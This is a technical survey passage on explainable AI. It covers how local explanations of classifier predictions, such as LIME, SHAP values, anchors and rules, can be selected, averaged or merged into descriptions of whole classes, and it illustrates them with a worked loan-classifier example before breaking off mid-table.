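# Combining local explanations into descriptions of a classifier's behaviour over larger regions

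## Classifiers as partitions, and explanations of single predictions

A classifier is a function that assigns every input to one of a finite number of classes. A bank's classifier may sort loan applications into "approve" and "deny", and an image classifier may sort photographs into a thousand kinds of object. Many of the most accurate classifiers are large neural networks or ensembles of decision trees, and nobody can tell from their parameters why a given input received its class. Researchers in explainable AI have developed many methods for explaining single predictions. Such a local explanation may be enough for an applicant who asks about her own case, but an auditor usually wants a description of how the classifier behaves throughout a region of inputs, or for everything it assigns to one class.

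In their survey for practitioners, *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021) describe understanding a model gradually, starting with single instances, then moving to clusters of instances, larger parts of the model, and finally the whole model. Each of these steps needs a rule for combining explanations, and the choice of rule matters a great deal.

### The partition by predicted class

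The set of all inputs a classifier can receive is its feature space, with one dimension for each feature. Write f for the classifier and f(x) for the class it gives to input x. The decision region of class c is then

F_c = {x : f(x) = c},

the set of all inputs to which f gives that class. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, call the same set a class space and point out that these sets partition the feature space. Every input receives some class, so the regions together cover the space, and no input receives two classes, so no two regions overlap. The parts of a partition are its cells. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, states the same idea in logic: a classifier is a set of mutually exclusive and exhaustive formulas, one for each class. With continuous features the boundary between two classes needs some care. Mullins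 (2019), in *Identifying the Most Explainable Classifier*, moves the boundary points into a separate set of zero volume so that they do not disturb his proofs.

One example is a loan classifier with three binary features: S (the applicant is salaried), I (the applicant has a high income) and G (the applicant has a guarantor). It approves the loan if S = 1 and I = 1, or if S = 0 and G = 1. Each input is written as the values of S, I and G in that order, so 110 is a salaried applicant with a high income and no guarantor.

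| Input | S | I | G | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | deny |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 010 | 0 | 1 | 0 | deny |
| 011 | 0 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | deny |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | 1 | deny |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 0 | approve |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |

The partition has two cells of four inputs each.

The definition does not require a decision region to be connected. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) gives about the smallest possible example, a classifier of two binary features whose positive class is {00, 11}. Changing 00 to 11 one feature at a time means passing through 01 or 10, which are both negative, so the positive region has two separate pieces. The approved region of the loan classifier is a single piece, because the sequence 110, 111, 011, 001 changes one feature at each step and never leaves the region.

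For neural networks, the matter is only partly settled. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) examines whether deep networks create one large region per class or many small ones. Its algorithm takes two inputs with the same predicted class and tries to connect them by a chain of straight segments that stays within that class. The algorithm found such paths for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, according to the summary in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018). This result covers only the pairs of photographs tested, so a class could still have a small isolated region that contains none of them.

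*Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) proves that certain networks whose hidden layers are no wider than the input can produce only connected regions. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* restates the exact conditions: no layer is wider than the one before it, each weight matrix has full rank, and the activation function is continuous, strictly increasing and takes every real value. The widely used rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, fails the activation condition, so the theorem does not cover ordinary ReLU networks. More recent experiments, in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026), use loops instead of paths and test whether a two-dimensional patch can fill a loop without leaving the region. If it can, the region has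 no hole there, which is a stronger property than being in one piece.

### Obtaining the partition

How much of the partition one can write down depends on the classifier. A decision tree gives it exactly. Each leaf corresponds to the conjunction of the tests on the path from the root, and the decision region of a class is the union of the leaves that carry its label. Darwiche works through a tree with two numeric features, age and body mass index (BMI). Its tests split age at 18 and 40, and BMI at 25, 27 and 30, so the classifier treats two people the same if their values fall in the same intervals. The class "yes" consists of everyone under 18 with a BMI of at least 30, everyone from 18 to 39 with a BMI of at least 27, and everyone aged 40 or over with a BMI of at least 25. The infinite feature space thus reduces to twelve combinations of intervals, six of which are in the class. The loan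 classifier is also a small tree, which tests S at the root, then I on one side and G on the other, and two of its four leaves lead to approval.

A ReLU network also has a partition finer than the one by class. When we fix which units are active and which output zero, every remaining operation is linear, so the network computes a single linear function (plus a constant). *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow* (2023) restates the resulting theorem that the feature space divides into finitely many parts, with one linear function on each. The predicted class is the one with the largest output, as *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) explains. Within one part, comparing two outputs gives a linear inequality, so a decision region is a finite union of polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides. The 2018 paper also points out that a single forward pass is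 enough to compute the linear function that applies at an input.

Listing all the parts is harder, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Counting them also takes some care, because adjacent parts with different patterns of active units can share the same linear function, for example where a whole layer outputs zero (*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, 2019).

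Often only the developer has the parameters, and everyone else can only query the classifier as a black box. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, work this way with a network that predicts people's preferences among recipes. They sample inputs, query the network, and fit logical rules to its outputs, without the original training data. In such cases, one has only a finite sample X and, for each class c, the subset X_c of sampled inputs that the classifier assigns to c. Membership in X_c depends on the predicted class, not the true one, so an applicant whom the bank should have turned down belongs to the approved sample if the classifier approved her. Labbaf and colleagues stress that the classifier's behaviour between the sampled points remains unknown. A different sample can also yield a different explanation, a weakness that Carrillo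 and colleagues attribute to all methods that use only inputs and outputs.

### Attributions

An attribution is a local explanation that gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which obtains these numbers by fitting a simple model around the input. LIME first rewrites the input as a list of recognisable parts, such as the words of a text or patches of an image, each present or absent. It then removes parts at random, runs the classifier on the altered inputs, and weights each output by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the altered input's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. The explanation is a linear model with a limited number of nonzero coefficients, fitted to the weighted outputs.

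As an example, they apply it to a text classifier that separates posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one prediction showed a problem that could not be seen from the accuracy alone. It gave high weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

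SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Here the features are the players and the output is the gain. For a set T of features, let v(T) be the expected output when only the features in T are known to have the values they take in x and the others vary as in some reference distribution. With n features, the attribution to feature i is

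φ_i = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T with i added) − v(T) ],

where the sum runs over all sets T that do not contain i. The second bracket is the change in expected output on learning feature i when one already knows T. The first bracket is the share of all orders of learning the features in which exactly T comes before i, so φ_i is the average change over all orders.

The attributions sum to the output at x minus the base value v(∅), the expected output when nothing is known. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy. They prove that only Shapley values have this property and two others: absent features get zero, and a feature's attribution never decreases when the model changes so that the feature's contribution stays the same or grows in every context. LIME is also additive, but its weighting is heuristic, and its attributions need not have these properties.

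For the loan classifier, count approval as 1 and denial as 0, and take as reference the uniform distribution, in which all eight inputs are equally likely. For input 110, v(T) is the share of approvals among the inputs that agree with 110 on the features in T:

| Known features | Inputs that agree | v(T) |
|---|---|---|
| none | all eight | 1/2 |
| S = 1 | 100, 101, 110, 111 | 1/2 |
| I = 1 | 010, 011, 110, 111 | 3/4 |
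| G = 0 | 000, 010, 100, 110 | 1/4 |
| S = 1, I = 1 | 110, 111 | 1 |
| S = 1, G = 0 | 100, 110 | 1/2 |
| I = 1, G = 0 | 010, 110 | 1/2 |
| all three | 110 | 1 |

With three features, the weight is 1/3 when T is empty or holds both other features, and 1/6 when it holds one of them. Hence:

φ_S = 1/3 (1/2 − 1/2) + 1/6 (1 − 3/4) + 1/6 (1/2 − 1/4) + 1/3 (1 − 1/2) = 1/4

φ_I = 1/3 (3/4 − 1/2) + 1/6 (1 − 1/2) + 1/6 (1/2 − 1/4) + 1/3 (1 − 1/2) = 3/8

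φ_G = 1/3 (1/4 − 1/2) + 1/6 (1/2 − 1/2) + 1/6 (1/2 − 3/4) + 1/3 (1 − 1) = −1/8

The three numbers sum to 1/2, the difference between the base value of 1/2 and the output of 1. The same procedure gives the values for the other approved inputs.

| Approved input | φ_S | φ_I | φ_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1/4 | 3/8 | −1/8 |
| 111 | 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| 011 | 0 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| 001 | 1/4 | −1/8 | 3/8 |

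These numbers depend on the reference. If we compare 110 with the single input 000 instead of the uniform distribution, its values become 1/2, 1/2 and 0, because neither input has a guarantor. The uniform reference also treats the features as independent, which Lundberg and Lee list as an optional assumption that makes the expectations easier to compute. Among real applicants, salary and income surely go together, so the uniform reference averages over some combinations of features that rarely occur.

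Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed for neural networks, compares the input x with one chosen baseline x′, such as a black image. A gradient measures how fast the output F changes with each feature at a point. The method moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and accumulates the gradient on the way:

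IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

Their one-variable example shows why the gradient at the input alone is not enough. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline x = 0. Integrated gradients attribute the full change of 1 to x, and in general the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′).

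Two attributions can both sum to the correct total and still disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients assign the whole output to x₁, while the Shapley value assigns half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other "seems somewhat subjective". A regional description built from attributions therefore depends on the choice of method as well as the choice of reference.

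### Local rules and sufficient reasons

A local rule has the form "if these conditions hold, the class is c". In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) search for rules of this kind, which they call anchors. An anchor is a set of conditions that the input meets and under which the classifier gives the same class with at least a chosen probability, 0.95 in their experiments. The basic search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step it estimates by sampling how often the classifier gives the same class under each candidate rule, and keeps the best candidate. It stops when the rule passes the threshold with high confidence. For a model of 400 boosted trees that predicts whether a loan will go bad, one anchor for a bad loan was a FICO credit score of 649 or less. In the middle of the range the score alone was not enough, and the anchor for a good loan combined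 a score of 649 to 699 with a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000.

For input 110, the table of v(T) already contains the probabilities the search needs. The classifier approves half of all inputs. Of the single conditions, I = 1 gives the highest probability of approval, 3/4. Adding G = 0 lowers that probability to 1/2, while adding S = 1 raises it to 1, and the search ends with the rule "if S = 1 and I = 1, approve".

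*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) defines a sufficient reason as a minimal set of an input's feature values that fixes the class whatever values the other features take. The only sufficient reason for 110 is {S = 1, I = 1}, the same conditions as in the anchor. Unlike an anchor, though, a sufficient reason cannot have exceptions. An input can also have several sufficient reasons, as 111 does.

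### Coverage, precision and prediction fidelity

The anchors work formally defines two measures for rules, coverage and precision. Coverage is the share of the inputs under consideration to which a rule applies. Among the inputs to which a rule applies, precision is the share that the classifier assigns to the rule's class. The rule "if S = 1 and I = 1, approve" has precision 1 and applies to two of the eight inputs, a coverage of 1/4. Its coverage is 1/2 when measured over the approved inputs alone, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs it was measured over. The shorter rule "if I = 1, approve" covers half of all inputs, but its precision is only 3/4 because the classifier denies 010.

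Mullins measures coverage by the radius of the largest ball that contains the input and stays within its class. He proves that only a two-class linear classifier, ignoring its boundary, has unlimited coverage at every point, so for any other classifier some explanations have limited coverage.

Attributions have no built-in coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a film-review classifier in which "not" contributes to a positive classification of "not bad". A reader who applies that to "not good" will predict the wrong class. LIME does not indicate where its linear model stops being valid.

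A third measure, prediction fidelity, applies to descriptions that name a class for every input. It is the share of inputs on which the description and the classifier agree. "Approve exactly when I = 1" disagrees with the classifier on 010 and 001, so its fidelity is 6/8. "Approve exactly when S = 1 and I = 1" also has a fidelity of 6/8, with errors on 011 and 001. Fidelity does not show that the first description approves someone whom the classifier denies, while the second never does.

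### Four correct explanations and no description

The Shapley values of the four approved inputs are all correct, but it is hard to see from them how approval works. Being salaried contributes 1/4 towards approval at 110, but so does not being salaried at 001. At 111 and 011, the feature S receives zero, although it determines which of the other two features the classifier uses. For a salaried applicant, G never changes the class, yet it receives −1/8 at 110 and 1/8 at 111 because the reference includes unsalaried applicants, for whom a guarantor is decisive. A reader who takes these values as a description of salaried applicants will wrongly conclude that a guarantor helps them.

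Describing approval therefore requires a way to generalize from such explanations, and researchers have proposed five main ones. The first is to select a few representative explanations of a class, or average all of them, and let the result stand for the class. The second is to merge local rules into a single set of rules for each class. The third is to group inputs with similar explanations and describe each group. The fourth is to split the feature space until the local effects within each part agree, to avoid aggregation bias, the error of using an average of differing effects to describe each case. The fifth and strictest is to combine only explanations proved to hold over a whole region.

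## Summarising a predicted class by selecting or averaging explanations

The simplest way to describe a class is to show a few of its local explanations or average them all. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) make the strongest case for this approach in *Explainable AI for Trees*. They argue that explaining every input in a data set represents the model's global structure while keeping each explanation faithful to the model at its own input, which a single simple model of the whole cannot guarantee. In one of their simulations, the outcome depended only on age and body mass index, yet a linear model gave weight to irrelevant features once the relationship became moderately curved. They trained that model on outcomes rather than on another model's outputs, but a linear surrogate has the same problem when the model it approximates is curved.

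The approach also works for any classifier, since LIME and sampled Shapley values need only its outputs. It often takes little compute. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop.

### Selecting explanations by the features they show

Ribeiro and colleagues start from the reader's limited patience. Let B be the number of explanations she is willing to look at. Their procedure, submodular pick, chooses B inputs whose explanations together show the important features with little repetition. It first explains all n inputs and records in W_ij the absolute weight of feature j in the explanation of input i. For text, the importance of feature j is

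I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij),

so a word that helps to explain many documents scores highly. The value of a set V of inputs is then

c(V) = the sum of I_j over all features j with W_ij > 0 for at least one i in V.

The procedure starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the input that raises c(V) most, until it has B inputs. Finding the best set exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. But c is submodular, meaning that adding an input to a set never raises c more than adding it to a smaller set inside that one. This guarantees that the greedy procedure reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

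Ribeiro and colleagues call c(V) coverage, but it measures the importance of the features shown, not the share of inputs to which a description applies.

For the loan classifier, running the procedure on the approved inputs alone gives a summary of approval. With Shapley values in place of LIME weights, the absolute values over the four approved inputs sum to 1/2 for S and 1 each for I and G, so the importances are about 0.71, 1 and 1. Input 110 has a nonzero value for all three features, so it reaches the maximum of 2.71 by itself. A summary containing only 110 is therefore optimal by this measure, but its reader never learns that an unsalaried applicant needs a guarantor. This is less of a problem for text, because each explanation keeps perhaps ten words out of a vocabulary of thousands and different documents show different words.

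Ribeiro and colleagues tested the procedure with a simulated user. They gave product reviews ten artificial features that were linked to the class in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests with validation accuracies within 0.1% of each other and test accuracies at least 5% apart. The simulated user saw B explanations from each forest, distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in them, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that relied on such features. Over 800 runs, the user chose the better forest more often when submodular pick selected the inputs than when they were selected at random, especially when B was small. Submodular pick also helped human subjects. This is good evidence that a few selected explanations can expose a feature the classifier should not use, although the task did not require anyone to work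 out how features combine.

Submodular pick can also take more computation than the small number of displayed explanations suggests. It needs a LIME explanation of every observation before it can choose any, as the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, a large image classifier, so explaining a thousand photographs at that rate would take about a week.

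### Selecting local models by the inputs they predict

A local explanation that can itself predict a class can be judged more directly, by how many inputs it classifies correctly. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (Li, Cummings and Mintz, 2020) fits a simple local model g_i around each data point x_i and uses it to explain the points within a radius r_i. The coverage of a set of such models is the number of data points that fall within the radius of at least one of them. The set's fidelity is the lowest prediction fidelity of any model in it, measured within that model's radius. The paper uses the minimum rather than the average because it is aimed at medical uses, where a minimum standard of care applies. The task is to choose at most K models that maximise coverage, subject to a fidelity of at least φ.

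They write this as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables are whole numbers, and leave it to commercial software. Let w_i = 1 if model i is in the set, z_ij = 1 if it covers point x_j, and y_j = 1 if any chosen model covers x_j. The program maximises Σ_j y_j. A model can cover a point only if it is in the set and the point is in its ball, and the fidelity condition for each model i is

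Σ_j ( [g_i(x_j) = f(x_j)] − φ ) z_ij ≥ 0,

where the square bracket is 1 if the two classes agree and 0 otherwise. With φ = 0.9, each error subtracts 0.9 and each correct point adds 0.1, so one error needs nine correct points to make up for it. There is a gap in the constraints as printed, however. Nothing forces z_ij to be 1 for every point in a chosen ball, so the software may leave out points on which the model errs, and the guarantee then holds only for the points it counts.

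On the loan classifier, this criterion does much better than submodular pick. Suppose the distance between two inputs is the number of features in which they differ, and every radius is 1. Around 110, the model "approve exactly when S = 1 and I = 1" is right on all four inputs in its ball (110, 010, 100 and 111). Around 001, the model "approve exactly when S = 0 and G = 1" is right on all four in its ball (001, 101, 011 and 000). Together, the two models cover all eight inputs without error. The example favours this criterion because the classifier consists of exactly two such rules.

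Li and colleagues tried the method on data from 779 people in a Parkinson's disease study, including 231 healthy controls. A random forest predicted either whether a person had the disease or which of five groups they belonged to (four courses of the disease, or no disease). At every K, the method covered more people than submodular pick or a selection of anchors did. With five groups and φ = 0.9, its fidelity was about 90%, but it covered only 40–50% of the people. Decision trees fitted to the whole data set had a fidelity of about 70% and covered everyone. These figures are hard to compare, because a tree's fidelity may also exceed 70% on the half of the data that is easiest to explain. In the two-class task, the method did not beat the trees on fidelity or coverage.

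Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, select local models by which inputs they fit, without using balls. They noticed that the local model for one input often fits its neighbours nearly as well, so most of a large collection is redundant. Their method, ExplainReduce, computes the loss of every local model on every input, where the loss measures the distance from the original model's output. It then picks k local models, called proxies, to maximise the share of inputs for which at least one proxy has a loss below a tolerance ε, to minimise the average loss when each input gets its best proxy, or to give these two aims equal weight. They use a greedy algorithm for all three options, with the same 63% guarantee, which applies to the reduction in loss for the second.

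The experiments cover twelve data sets, six with numerical outputs and six with classes, ranging from 2,059 used cars to 266,421 simulated particle jets. On the data sets for which Seppäläinen and colleagues show detailed results, five proxies matched or beat the full set of 500 local models on test data, and adding more proxies brought little improvement. In a smaller test with 100 LIME explanations and k = 5, greedy selection covered on average 78–86% of the inputs on four data sets, compared with 80–87% for the exact optimum. ExplainReduce and submodular pick made their selections in seconds, while the integer program of Li and colleagues and GLocalX, a method for merging local rules, took hundreds or thousands of seconds on the same hardware. These times exclude computing the local explanations.

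Their most instructive example is a random forest that separates quark jets from gluon jets. Four proxies were enough to summarise 500 explanations, and the proxies' coefficients agree with particle physics, for instance by associating wider jets with gluons.

The coverage figures need some caution because an input counts as covered if any proxy fits it, and one must know the classifier's output to tell which proxy that is. For a two-class problem, the pair "always approve" and "always deny" would cover every input perfectly without explaining any of the classifier's decisions. To be informative, a set of proxies needs a rule for deciding which one applies where, and ExplainReduce does not look for one. Seppäläinen and colleagues say their main limitation is that the selection ignores where in the feature space each proxy's inputs lie. For new inputs they use the proxy of the nearest training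 input, so the test losses are better evidence than the coverage. Those losses were mostly good, but not on Adult, a census data set used to predict income. There a single linear model had a lower test loss than even the full set of local models, although it came within the tolerance for only about 60% of the people.

### Averaging attributions

Averaging combines all the explanations into one number per feature. The most common version is the mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average size of a feature's attribution, ignoring its sign. It is still standard in applied work. For example, *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) computes it on held-out data for three kinds of model and combines the results into a consensus ranking of features.

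Averaging Shapley values is mathematically justified because local accuracy also holds for groups, so a group's mean attributions sum to its mean output minus the base value. Cavus, Stańdo and Biecek (2023), in *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer*, use this additivity to explain a model's predictions for one team's shots at a time. Their model, built from data on 315,430 shots in five European leagues, estimates the chance that a shot becomes a goal. For Napoli, distance and angle to the goal lowered the average prediction in 2021/22 and raised it in 2022/23, when the team won the league. But such averages explain the model's outputs for the group, not the team's results. Lille's average prediction per shot was higher in the season it finished tenth (0.295) than in the season it won the title (0.267).

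The signed mean can summarise attributions for a group or a class but not for the whole feature space. The average of v(T) over the reference distribution equals the base value for every set T, so every feature's mean attribution is zero. Global rankings therefore use absolute values, which omit the direction of each effect.

Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, set out the assumptions behind three other ways of averaging LIME explanations of text. The first is the importance score from submodular pick, I_j = √(Σ_i |W_ij|). It is based on the assumptions that features with larger attributions have larger effects and that features which occur more often do too. Van der Linden and colleagues doubt both. The size of an attribution depends partly on how many features the explanation contains and on the prediction it approximates,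 so sizes from different documents may not be comparable. The assumption about frequency seems worse to them, because "the" and "and" occur everywhere.

Their first alternative divides by the number of documents in which the feature has a nonzero attribution:

I_j^avg = Σ_i |W_ij| / (number of i with W_ij ≠ 0).

How often a feature occurs no longer affects its average, but the formula assumes that the feature has a similar effect wherever it occurs. A word that is decisive for one class and irrelevant elsewhere gets a low average.

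The second alternative looks at how a feature's importance is spread over the predicted classes. Let S_c be the documents that the classifier assigns to class c, and let

p_cj = √(Σ_{i in S_c} |W_ij|) / Σ_{c′} √(Σ_{i in S_c′} |W_ij|)

be the share of feature j's importance that belongs to class c. The entropy H_j = −Σ_c p_cj log p_cj is zero if all of the importance lies in one class and largest if it is spread evenly. The homogeneity-weighted importance is

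I_j^H = [ 1 − (H_j − H_min) / (H_max − H_min) ] × I_j,

where H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies of any feature. Here the assumption is that an important feature points to a particular class. For a summary of class c, van der Linden and colleagues restrict the sums in I_j and I_j^avg to S_c but keep the entropy weight from all classes.

The formulas can give very different results. Suppose "the" has an attribution of 0.01 in each of 1,000 documents spread evenly over all classes, and "hockey" has an attribution of 0.5 in each of ten documents of one class.

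| Word | Summed importance | Average importance | Homogeneity-weighted importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | √10 ≈ 3.2 | 0.01 | 0 |
| hockey | √5 ≈ 2.2 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

Only the first formula ranks "the" higher. The entropy weight suits text, where most words are absent from most documents. It does not carry over easily to tables in which every input has every feature. In the loan classifier, each feature has the same total among approvals as among denials, so all three entropies are equal and the weight becomes 0/0.

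### Two tests on text classifiers

Van der Linden and colleagues compared the formulas by deleting words. They ranked all words by global importance, removed the highest-ranked words of each document one after another, and recorded how far the probability of the originally predicted class fell. With f(x⁰) for that probability in the full document and f(x^k) after k deletions, the score is

1/(K + 1) × Σ_k [ f(x⁰) − f(x^k) ], with k running from 0 to K,

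averaged over all test documents. A better ranking produces a larger and earlier fall. For comparison, they also deleted words at random, averaging five runs.

The first test used 3,000 sentences from film, product and business reviews, half of them positive. The classifier was a small recurrent network with an accuracy of 0.85, and K went up to 20. The second used about 20,000 newsgroup posts in 20 classes, a convolutional network with an accuracy of about 0.75, and K up to 50. In both tests, the summed importance did only slightly better than random deletion, and no better for the first few words. The other two formulas were clearly better. The plain average did best on the reviews and the homogeneity-weighted version did best on the newsgroups. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that the best formula differed because, with two classes, evidence against one is evidence for the other,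 whereas with twenty an explanation covers only the predicted class. The top words for individual newsgroups are consistent with this, since the words ranked highest by summed importance include common words and punctuation marks alongside informative words.

Both networks are tiny by present standards and LIME supplied all the explanations, so the ranking of the formulas may not hold for other models or explanation methods. The failure of the summed score still matters because submodular pick uses the same score to decide which features to show. However, deletion tests a ranking of single words and provides little evidence about features that work together.

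### The average approved applicant

For the loan classifier, the mean attribution to S over the four approved inputs is (1/4 + 0 + 0 + 1/4)/4 = 1/8. The means for the other features are computed in the same way.

| | S | I | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attribution | 1/8 | 3/16 | 3/16 |
| Mean absolute attribution | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Approved inputs that become denials if this feature alone changes | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

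The three means sum to 1/2, as additivity requires. Employment ranks last in both averages, although it decides which of the other two features counts, and the last row shows that changing S reverses an approval just as often as changing I or G. Its mean of 1/8 is ambiguous because the two inputs that produce it, 110 and 001, have opposite values of S. The mean therefore doesn't show that having a salary helps a little, or that lacking one does.

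A low rank can matter in practice if people use it to drop features. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) examines that use and observes that scientists tend to simply aggregate local attributions when they want a global picture. In the loan example, dropping S is no safer than dropping I or G. Whichever of the three is dropped, the best rule using the other two agrees with the classifier on six of the eight inputs.

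Taking absolute values does not solve the problem, because part of the cancellation happens before any averaging. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes how the changes that make up a single Shapley value can offset one another, leaving an influential feature with a value near zero. At 111, learning that S = 1 raises the expected output by 1/4 if one already knows that I = 1, and lowers it by 1/4 if one already knows that G = 1. These changes have equal weights and the remaining ones are zero, so S has a Shapley value of zero.

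### Showing more than the mean

Defenders of the approach can reply that the mean need not be the only summary. Showing 110 and 001 side by side would reveal the two routes to approval, and a reader could also group similar attributions before averaging them. Lundberg and colleagues look at the full set of attributions and find large but rare effects on mortality, which a mean would hide. The usual display is a beeswarm plot, which *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (2026) uses for truck components. For each feature, it draws one dot per input, placed by the attribution and coloured by the feature's value. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) instead reports statistics, including the mean absolute attribution and the correlation between a feature's value and its attribution. According to *φ-Table* (2025), however, the common format is still a ranking by size,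 without direction, uncertainty, fidelity or stability.

A beeswarm plot of all eight inputs would help only partly with the loan classifier. The dots for S lie at −1/4, 0 and 1/4, with as many salaried as unsalaried applicants at each position, so employment and position are uncorrelated. A careful reader would conclude that employment matters for some applicants and that its direction depends on something else, but the plot for S does not show what that is.

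Lundberg and colleagues have a tool that does. Their SHAP interaction values divide the output among single features and pairs of features. Write s, i and g for the three features, each equal to 1/2 for yes and −1/2 for no. The classifier's output is then

f = 1/2 + i/2 + g/2 + s·i − s·g.

There is no term for s alone, so employment matters only in combination with income or the guarantor. An ordinary Shapley value gives each feature half of every product it appears in, so S receives (s·i − s·g)/2. At 111 the two products are equal and cancel. If they are kept separate, each has an absolute value of 1/4 at every input, so their mean absolute values show that S matters as part of two pairs.

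This repairs the summary for three features, but the summary becomes long for realistic models. One data set that Lundberg and colleagues use, on chronic kidney disease, has 333 features and therefore 55,278 pairs. They estimate that methods which only query the model would need over three years of processor time to compute the interaction values, compared with almost two days for ordinary Shapley values. Their own algorithm avoids this long computation, but it works only for models built from trees. A table of pairs would still have no entry for a dependence among three features.

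## Merging local rules into one set of rules per class

Unlike an average attribution, a local rule shows which inputs it came from, because its conditions define where it applies. For the loan classifier, the rule "if S = 1 and I = 1, approve" explains 110 and 111, and "if S = 0 and G = 1, approve" explains 001 and 011. The two rules joined by "or" describe the approved region exactly. They also show the role of employment, which the averages hid.

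A description made of rules is also easy to test. Unlike a ranking of features, it predicts the class of new inputs, so anyone can compute its precision, coverage and prediction fidelity on held-out data.

In *GLocalX*, Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021) argue that even a complicated classifier's boundary is probably simple enough near a single input for a short rule to describe it. They expect similar inputs to have similar rules, and similar rules to combine into slightly more general ones. However, a more general rule may no longer be true.

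One can avoid this difficulty by selecting rules without changing them, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with anchors. Their procedure picks k anchors with high precision, each of which must cover at least one input that the others do not. But the user has to choose k in advance, and a low k can leave some classes without any rule, as Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) point out in *CFIRE*.

### GLocalX: merging rules in pairs

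GLocalX starts with one local rule for each of a set of inputs. In the experiments, the rules come from LORE, a method that generates artificial neighbours of an input, fits a small decision tree to the classifier's outputs on them, and returns the branch that contains the input. Each rule begins as a rule set of its own. The algorithm then looks for the two most similar rule sets, where similarity is

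(number of inputs that both cover) / (number of inputs that at least one of them covers).

Two rules with different conditions therefore count as similar if they apply to mostly the same inputs.

To merge two rule sets, GLocalX draws a batch of inputs (128 in the experiments) and checks which rules cover each one. If the rules covering an input predict the same class, it joins them. It drops features that appear in only one rule, and gives each feature that appears in both an interval that covers both rules' ranges. For example, "deny office clerks aged 50 or over" and "deny anyone aged 40 or over" become "deny anyone aged 40 or over".

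A join can turn two correct rules into an incorrect one. Input 111 has two sufficient reasons, which give the rules "if S = 1 and I = 1, approve" and "if I = 1 and G = 1, approve". Both have a precision of 1, but their join, "if I = 1, approve", has a precision of only 3/4. Merging also does not automatically preserve proven guarantees. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) provides a guarantee for its local explanations but not for the global rules built from them.

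If two rules cover the same input but disagree on its class, GLocalX keeps the one with higher fidelity and narrows the other. It narrows each feature's range separately, which can remove much more than the overlap. In Setzu and colleagues' example, one rule denies loans to unemployed people aged 25 or over who ask for at least 10,000, and the other accepts managers aged 20 or over who ask for more than 8,000. After the cut, the second rule applies only to managers aged 20 to 25 who ask for 8,000 to 10,000. A 40-year-old manager is no longer covered, although the denial rule never applied to her. GLocalX would not actually change this pair, because nobody satisfies both rules, but rules that do overlap lose inputs in the same way.

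GLocalX accepts a merge only if it does not worsen the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. It measures fit by fidelity and complexity by the average number of conditions per rule. If a merge fails this test, the algorithm tries the next most similar pair. It stops when no pair passes or only one rule set is left. It then keeps the rules with the highest fidelity for each class, up to a number the user chooses.

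Setzu and colleagues tested the method on census incomes (Adult), criminal reoffending (COMPAS), credit risk (German) and a private data set on Italian tax fraud (Diva). They compared it with surrogates fitted directly to the classifier's predictions: a full decision tree, a tree limited to a depth of four, and CPAR, which learns a set of rules. They also tested all the local rules without merging them. The table shows prediction fidelity on held-out data, with the reported number of rules in brackets.

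| Data and classifier | GLocalX | Shallow tree | Full tree | CPAR | All local rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
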